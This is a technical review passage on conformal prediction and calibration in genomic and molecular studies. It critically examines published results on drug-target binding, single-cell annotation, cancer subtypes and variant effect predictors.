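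## What genomic and molecular studies have measured

Genomic data can break exchangeability even when the population stays the same. Relatives share genes, cells from one donor share that donor's genome and medical history, and samples from one laboratory batch share technical artifacts. Prediction errors within such a group tend to be correlated, so a case from a new family, donor or batch is not exchangeable with the calibration cases.

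Correlation between cells from the same donor can greatly reduce the information in a calibration set. The standard formula for effective sample size is n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of cells, m is the number of cells per donor, and ρ is the correlation between misses on two cells from the same donor. If a calibration set has 3,000 cells from each of three donors and ρ is 0.05, its 9,000 cells provide about as much information about coverage in a fourth donor as 60 independent cells would.

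Batches also leave clear traces in the data. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, used features built on pairs of genes to train classifiers to identify the source of single-cell measurements. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.85 to 0.87 at identifying the donor of immune cells from 21 people, 0.94 to 0.96 at identifying the donor of lung cells from four people, and 0.96 to 0.99 at identifying the laboratory method. A predictive model can pick up the same traces, so its errors may change with the donor or method.

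### Ancestry groups as computed clusters

Geneticists often compute ancestry groups instead of asking people which group they belong to. They reduce each person's genotype to a few principal components, the directions along which genotypes vary most, and assign the person to the nearest group in a reference panel. These groups are learned clusters, and their boundaries depend on the panel, the number of components and the cutoffs.

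If the panel and the assignment rule are fixed before calibration, each ancestry cluster can have its own Mondrian guarantee. Computing the components from the calibration genotypes and then projecting new people onto them is riskier. When there are far more genetic variants than people, projected points land systematically closer to the centre than the points that defined the components. A new person can then be assigned to a different cluster from a calibration case with nearly the same ancestry.

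*Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction* (Papangelou, Kyriakidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a Mondrian method for polygenic risk scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants. Calibrating separately by disease status, for example, would not ensure coverage in each ancestry cluster.

### Clusters of drugs and proteins

Rakhshaninejad, Jürgens and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Uncertainty Estimation in Drug-Target Interaction Prediction*, tested learned clusters on predictions of how strongly a drug binds to a protein. Their dataset, KIBA, has 118,036 measured pairs of 2,068 drugs and 229 proteins, about a quarter of all possible pairs. The score was the absolute error of a tree-based model, and the targets were 90% and 95%. They compared five ways of choosing the calibration pairs for a new pair:

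- **Pooled:** all calibration pairs.
- **Identity:** pairs that share the new pair's drug or its protein.
- **Score clusters:** k-means groups drugs by the 10th to 90th percentiles of their scores, and groups proteins in the same way, much as clustered conformal prediction groups classes. The calibration pairs are those whose drug or protein is in the same cluster as the new one.
- **Feature clusters:** the same, but k-means uses the chemical features of the drugs and the sequence features of the proteins.
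- **Nearest neighbours:** pairs that combine one of the 20 most similar drugs with one of the 20 most similar proteins.

If only the drug or only the protein has calibration data, the identity and cluster methods use that data alone. If neither has any, they use the pooled threshold.

The exact guarantee for clusters does not apply to this design because the method sets its threshold using pairs that match on either side, then applies it to pairs that match on both sides.

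The researchers divided the data in four ways. The table shows how much of the variation in binding strength the model explained, and which calibration method did best:

| Split | New to the model | Variation explained | Narrowest intervals | Smallest coverage gap per drug and protein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Neither | 57% | Score clusters | Score clusters |
| Drug | The drug | 38% | Identity | Identity |
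| Protein | The protein | 42% | Identity | Mostly score clusters |
| Drug and protein | Both | 15% | Score clusters | Score clusters |

Identity calibration worked well for new drugs because their proteins were already in the calibration data. By a rough calculation, the average protein had about 129 calibration pairs. For new proteins, the method had to calibrate by drug, and the average drug had only about 14 pairs, fewer than the 19 needed for a finite threshold at a 95% target. The intervals were still narrow on average and coverage fell below the target, which suggests that the method used the largest available score where the standard rule would have given an infinite interval.

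The nearest-neighbour method was also short of calibration cases. The 20 drugs and 20 proteins form 400 possible pairs, but a random split would put only about 25 of them in the calibration set. With 25 cases and a 90% target, coverage averages 92.3%, which may partly explain why this method covered too many pairs.

Under the drug split, every method had coverage below both targets. Rakhshaninejad and colleagues attribute such deviations partly to using one test set for all the methods. Another likely reason is that the calibration and test pairs involve different drugs and so are not exchangeable. The roughly 29,500 calibration pairs come from only about 517 drugs under the drug split and about 57 proteins under the protein split.

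The comparison favored score clusters because the researchers tried 33 combinations of the number of clusters and the share of data used for clustering, then reported the one with the smallest coverage gap. They appear to have measured that gap on the same test pairs as the final results. One option was a single cluster, which is nearly the same as pooled calibration, so the selected version could hardly do worse than pooling. The gaps per drug are also noisy. Under the random split, the average drug has about 14 test pairs, so chance would produce an average gap of 6 or 7 percentage points even if every drug had exactly 90% coverage.

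The last split is also easier for calibration than for the model, which has never seen the drugs or proteins. The researchers seem to have divided the held-out pairs at random between calibration and testing, so a test drug would usually have calibration pairs of its own, which determine its score cluster. A laboratory with a new compound has no scores for it and can't assign it to a score cluster. Feature clusters don't have this limitation, but they performed worse here.

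### Cell types in single-cell data

Single-cell RNA sequencing measures gene activity in individual cells. Researchers often label the cells with a classifier trained on a reference dataset in which experts have identified the cell types. In *Conformal inference for reliable single cell RNA-seq annotation*, López-De-Castro, García-Galindo and colleagues (2025) instead assigned each cell a set of possible types. They ran ten experiments on human lung, pancreas and breast cells and on mouse embryos, repeating each configuration 20 times. They compared a single threshold for all cell types, a separate threshold for each type, and a separate threshold for each cluster of types.

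New samples can contain cell types that are missing from the reference, and no prediction set can be right for those cells. The method therefore screens the cells first:

1. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses a cell's measurements and then reconstructs them, on the reference cells.
2. Measure the reconstruction error of each calibration cell and of the new cell.
3. Compute the new cell's p-value, which is roughly the share of calibration cells with an error at least as large.
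4. Reject the cell as unfamiliar if the p-value is at or below a cutoff. Otherwise, build its prediction set.

If the known cells are exchangeable with the calibration cells, a 5% cutoff rejects at most 5% of the known cells on average. But when the new type is rare, most rejected cells can be false alarms. Naive B cells, a type of immune cell, made up 1.54% of the healthy lung sample. A 5% cutoff that caught all of them could also reject about 5% of the other cells. In that case, about three quarters of the rejected cells would belong to known types.

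The p-values also help detect a shift, because they should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 if exchangeability holds. Healthy lung tissue had a small excess of low values. In lung tumours, the distribution was far from even, the screen rejected more known cells than the cutoff allowed, and the coverage of the prediction sets was further from the target than in healthy tissue.

In the pancreas experiments, López-De-Castro and colleagues used three donors as the reference and the fourth as the new sample. In one of the four experiments, coverage stayed well below the target even though the screen caught most of the unfamiliar cells at a 10% cutoff. Coverage recovered at higher cutoffs, probably because the screen also removed cells of known types that differed from those in the reference. Coverage then describes only the remaining cells, so users also need to know how many the screen rejected.

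Coverage also depended on the classifier. On breast tissue, a neural network came close to the target coverage with all three kinds of threshold. CellTypist, an existing annotation tool, did not reach the target, probably because the researchers had not corrected its inputs for technical differences between samples.

Separate thresholds for each cell type produced larger prediction sets. For very rare types, these thresholds could be so unstable that the average coverage gap was larger than with a pooled threshold, even though the researchers had already removed types with fewer than 60 cells. With 40% of the cells used for calibration, a type with 60 cells has about 24 calibration cells, which is enough for a finite threshold at a 95% target but not at 99%, where 99 are required. Cluster thresholds were a reasonable compromise at lower targets, but at 99% they gave completely uninformative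 sets, probably because the clusters also had too few calibration cells.

Biologists can also group cell types using existing knowledge. Corbetta's *scConform* software can produce prediction sets that follow the cell ontology, a hierarchy of known cell types. A cell that is hard to classify could then get the broad label "T cell" instead of a list of unrelated types.

### Moving a calibration to other cells

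*ConfPert* (Alwani and Wang) applies conformal prediction to predictions of the whole population of cells that results from a perturbation, meaning a drug or a genetic change. Its guarantees limit the distance between the predicted and observed populations, measured in six ways. The method can calibrate per gene, per perturbation, per population or within subgroups.

Alwani and Wang tested eight predictors with up to about 600 million parameters on five datasets. Predictors that output a whole distribution and had a sparse, additive structure came very close to the target coverage on the measures sensitive to variance. Alwani and Wang had preregistered the hypothesis that larger models would be less well calibrated. The hypothesis failed overall but held on the one non-cancer cell line, so they concluded that the effect of model size depends on the cell line. A single line is limited evidence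 about non-cancer cells in general.

Kendiukhov measured how well calibration transfers from one cell dataset to another. The task was to predict which genes respond when an experiment changes the activity of a given gene, and a calibrator converted the raw scores into probabilities. Calibrators trained on K562 cells, a leukaemia cell line, had an average error of 32 to 42 percentage points on T cells, compared with 0.2 to 3.1 points for calibrators trained on T cells.

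These calibrators adjust probabilities and do not set conformal thresholds. But a conformal threshold can fail for the same reason, since it also relies on a score meaning the same thing in both datasets. The cell type and the experiment changed together, so the result does not show which caused the failure.

Kendiukhov also built conformal prediction sets for the same kind of task, with a target of 95% coverage. Two of the scoring methods reached the target, but for one of them only 13.4% of the sets contained a single answer.

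### Drug response and lymphoma subtypes

Papangelou and colleagues built three examples from existing data to illustrate conformal prediction in genomic medicine. The first predicted whether patients with rheumatoid arthritis or Crohn's disease would respond to the drug infliximab. The second assigned lymphomas to three molecular subtypes, and the third predicted the concentration of the cancer drug afatinib needed to halve cell survival.

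| Task | Test cases | Target | Coverage | Sets with several labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infliximab response (78 patients in total) | 16 | 95% | 93.8% | 12.5% |
| Lymphoma subtype, same dataset (1,311 samples) | 104 | 95% | 95.2% | 35.6% |
| Lymphoma subtype, separate dataset | 789 | 95% | 96.7% | 38% |
| Afatinib response (677 cell lines) | about 135 | 90% | 92.6% | not applicable |

The infliximab result is one error in 16 patients, which is compatible with a true coverage anywhere from about 70% to nearly 100%.

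The lymphoma result is stronger because it comes from a large separate dataset. The two datasets differed on a statistical test, but coverage stayed above the target. Both used the same type of gene-expression array and the same kind of preserved tissue, so the difference may have been too small to matter. The underlying classifier was wrong for 129 of the 789 samples when it had to give a single label. Conformal prediction made 26 errors but gave 302 samples two or three labels.

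Coverage could still be lower in one subtype than overall. Molecular high-grade lymphoma, an aggressive form, made up about 16% of the classified samples in the original dataset. If it made up the same share of the separate dataset and all the errors were in this subtype, its coverage would be only about 80%.

The original dataset also had 278 samples that earlier researchers could not assign to any of the three subtypes. The conformal method assigned 84 of them to a single subtype, but its guarantee doesn't apply to these samples because they may not belong to any of the three.

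The afatinib intervals met their coverage target but gave little useful information. Every interval was the prediction plus or minus 6.77, while the true concentrations ranged from 0.003 to 675. For a highly sensitive cell line with a predicted value of 0.01, the interval includes impossible negative concentrations and values hundreds of times the prediction. Errors on a logarithmic scale would probably be a better score for these data.

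### Pancreatic cancer in a second cohort

Yasar, Yagin and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, studied two subtypes of pancreatic cancer, called classical and basal-like, which respond differently to chemotherapy. They trained a classifier on 140 tumours from one US collection, CPTAC, and tested it on 150 from another, TCGA. They calibrated separately for each subtype and counted a case as an abstention if its set contained both subtypes or neither. Each cell gives coverage followed by the share of abstentions:

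| Calibration tumours | 95% target | 90% target | 80% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 from CPTAC | 84.7% / 0.7% | 84.7% / 0.7% | 84.7% / 0.7% |
| 70 from CPTAC | 93.3% / 20.0% | 82.0% / 8.0% | 76.7% / 16.7% |
| 37 from TCGA | 98.4% / 60.9% | 97.3% / 49.5% | 89.3% / 6.5% |

Yasar and colleagues attribute the low coverage mainly to differences between the two collections. They point out that four conformal methods, including weighted conformal prediction, all had coverage of about 85% or less at the 95% target. But nearly every prediction set contained exactly one subtype, so coverage could hardly exceed the classifier's accuracy, which was also about 85%. The agreement between the methods is therefore weak evidence about the cause.

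The smallest calibration set was also too small for the guarantee. A 95% target requires at least 19 tumours of each subtype, and the set had nine of one and twelve of the other. The researchers used an uncorrected quantile, which keeps the threshold finite but limits average coverage to 90% for the first subtype and 92% for the second when no scores are tied. Part of the shortfall would therefore be expected even if the collections did not differ.

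The larger CPTAC set had enough tumours, but its results are noisy. With an uncorrected quantile and no shift, coverage at the 90% target would average about 88%, with a standard deviation of roughly 4 points. The observed 82.0% is lower, but chance could plausibly explain the difference.

There is still good reason to suspect a shift, because the researchers assigned the "true" subtypes by comparing each tumour's gene activity with that of the other tumours in its collection. The same tumour could therefore get a different label in a different collection. An independent labelling method agreed with these labels for 78.6% of CPTAC tumours and 70.7% of TCGA tumours.

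Recalibrating on 37 TCGA tumours brought coverage above every target, but at the 95% target the method abstained on 61% of cases. The paper's descriptions of this calibration set contradict each other, so its composition is unclear. An even split between the subtypes would give about 18 tumours of each, one short of the minimum for the 95% target, which could by itself explain many of the abstentions. The coverage figures average over both subtypes, so coverage could be lower for one of them.

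### Genetic variants, the closest clinical use

Learned groups have probably come closest to clinical use in the interpretation of genetic variants. The method used there is score calibration, which converts a score into a strength of evidence. Unlike conformal prediction, it does not provide a prediction set or a coverage guarantee.

A missense variant changes one amino acid in a protein. According to Chen, Fayer and colleagues (2026), in *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors*, about 90% of the missense variants in ClinVar, a public database, are of uncertain significance, so doctors can't use them to guide treatment. Variant effect predictors such as REVEL and AlphaMissense can score almost any of these variants. Laboratories turn the scores into evidence roughly as follows:

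1. Collect control variants that experts have already classified as pathogenic (disease-causing) or benign.
2. For a given range of scores, divide the share of pathogenic controls in that range by the share of benign controls. The result is a likelihood ratio.
3. Convert the ratio into points, from −4 for strong evidence that a variant is benign to +4 for strong evidence that it is pathogenic.
4. Add these points to those from other evidence, such as whether the variant occurs in affected relatives. The total determines the classification.

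Suppose a score range contains 20% of pathogenic controls and 1% of benign ones, a ratio of 20. If 10% of the variants in a gene are pathogenic, a variant with a score in this range has a 69% probability of being pathogenic. That probability is only 51% if the share of pathogenic variants in the gene is 5%, and 90% if the share is 32%. Chen and colleagues estimated that this share ranges from nearly 0% to 32.2% across 648 genes, with a median of 5%.

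Guidelines used to treat predictor scores as the weakest level of evidence. The ClinGen consortium, which develops standards for interpreting variants, later calibrated several predictors on controls pooled from all genes and allowed their scores to count as evidence up to the "strong" level (*Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification*). Pooling provides enough controls, but the resulting calibration, like a pooled conformal threshold, can be right on average and wrong for particular genes.

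*Calibration of variant effect predictors on genome-wide data masks heterogeneous performance* (2024) tested whether the genome-wide calibration of two predictors, REVEL and BayesDel, holds within individual genes. Across 3,668 genes, only about 10% of the gene-specific score ranges had enough controls to check. Of those, about 70% had more incorrect predictions than the recommendations implied. About 22% of the uncertain missense variants in these genes had scores in the ranges with too many incorrect predictions, so they could receive the wrong strength of evidence. The unchecked 90% of score ranges may be better or worse, since genes with many known variants are not a random sample.

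In *GAVIN*, published in 2017, separate thresholds for each gene raised median accuracy from 84.5% to 87.5% in the genes where the underlying predictor worked well. A gene can also be too broad a group. *Calibrated Variant Effect Prediction at the Residue Level Using Conditional Score Distributions* reports that predictors can look well calibrated on average but remain markedly miscalibrated within subgroups of variants, and it calibrates at the level of individual positions in the protein.

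### Clusters of protein domains

Chen and colleagues calibrated predictors separately for each of 132 genes. For each gene and predictor, they chose among 11 methods by simulating how far the resulting evidence would be from the truth. These genes make up about 3% of known disease genes, but they have a median of 565 uncertain variants, compared with 28 for a typical disease gene.

For another 2,637 genes, they scored every possible missense variant in each protein domain, a part of a protein that folds and functions as a unit. They then clustered domains with similar score distributions and pooled the controls within each cluster. They obtained 98 clusters for REVEL, 92 for AlphaMissense and 102 for a third predictor, MutPred2. They also estimated a separate starting share of pathogenic variants, as they had for individual genes.

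This clustering uses only the predictor's raw scores, so a domain with no classified variants can still join a cluster, unlike a rare class in clustered conformal prediction. But the method assumes that domains with similar overall score distributions also have similar distributions for pathogenic and benign variants. If high scores indicated disease in one domain and meant nothing in another, the two could still have identical overall distributions, and the clustering could not distinguish them.

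Calibrating individual genes raised the median share of variants with any evidence from 68% to 80%, and domain clusters raised it from 68% to 74%. More evidence is useful only if it is correct, so Chen and colleagues also compared the likelihood ratio in each score range with the ratio that its points imply. For the individually calibrated genes, the results were:

| Predictor | Genes where gene-specific calibration did better | Ties | Genes where genome-wide calibration did better |
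|---|---|---|---|
| REVEL | 65 | 10 | 26 |
| MutPred2 | 51 | 20 | 34 |
| AlphaMissense | 47 | 17 | 34 |

The improvement was clearest for REVEL and was not statistically significant for AlphaMissense. With gene-specific calibration, REVEL's evidence pointed in the right direction for 93% of controls in *MSH2*, a gene linked to inherited cancer, compared with 53% with genome-wide calibration. Across the calibrated genes, the new method assigned weaker evidence to 42% of pathogenic controls because its thresholds were stricter.

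These comparisons probably favour the new method, because the controls used to measure its accuracy appear to be the same ones used to set its thresholds. This bias should be smallest when the calibration curve is simple and the gene has many controls.

A conformal version could return "pathogenic", "benign" or both for each variant, with separate thresholds for the two classes in every domain cluster. At a 95% target, it would need at least 19 pathogenic and 19 benign controls per cluster, or about 3,700 controls for REVEL's 98 clusters if the controls were evenly distributed. Its guarantee would also require uncertain variants to be exchangeable with the controls. This is doubtful, since many variants are uncertain because they lack the evidence experts used to classify the controls.
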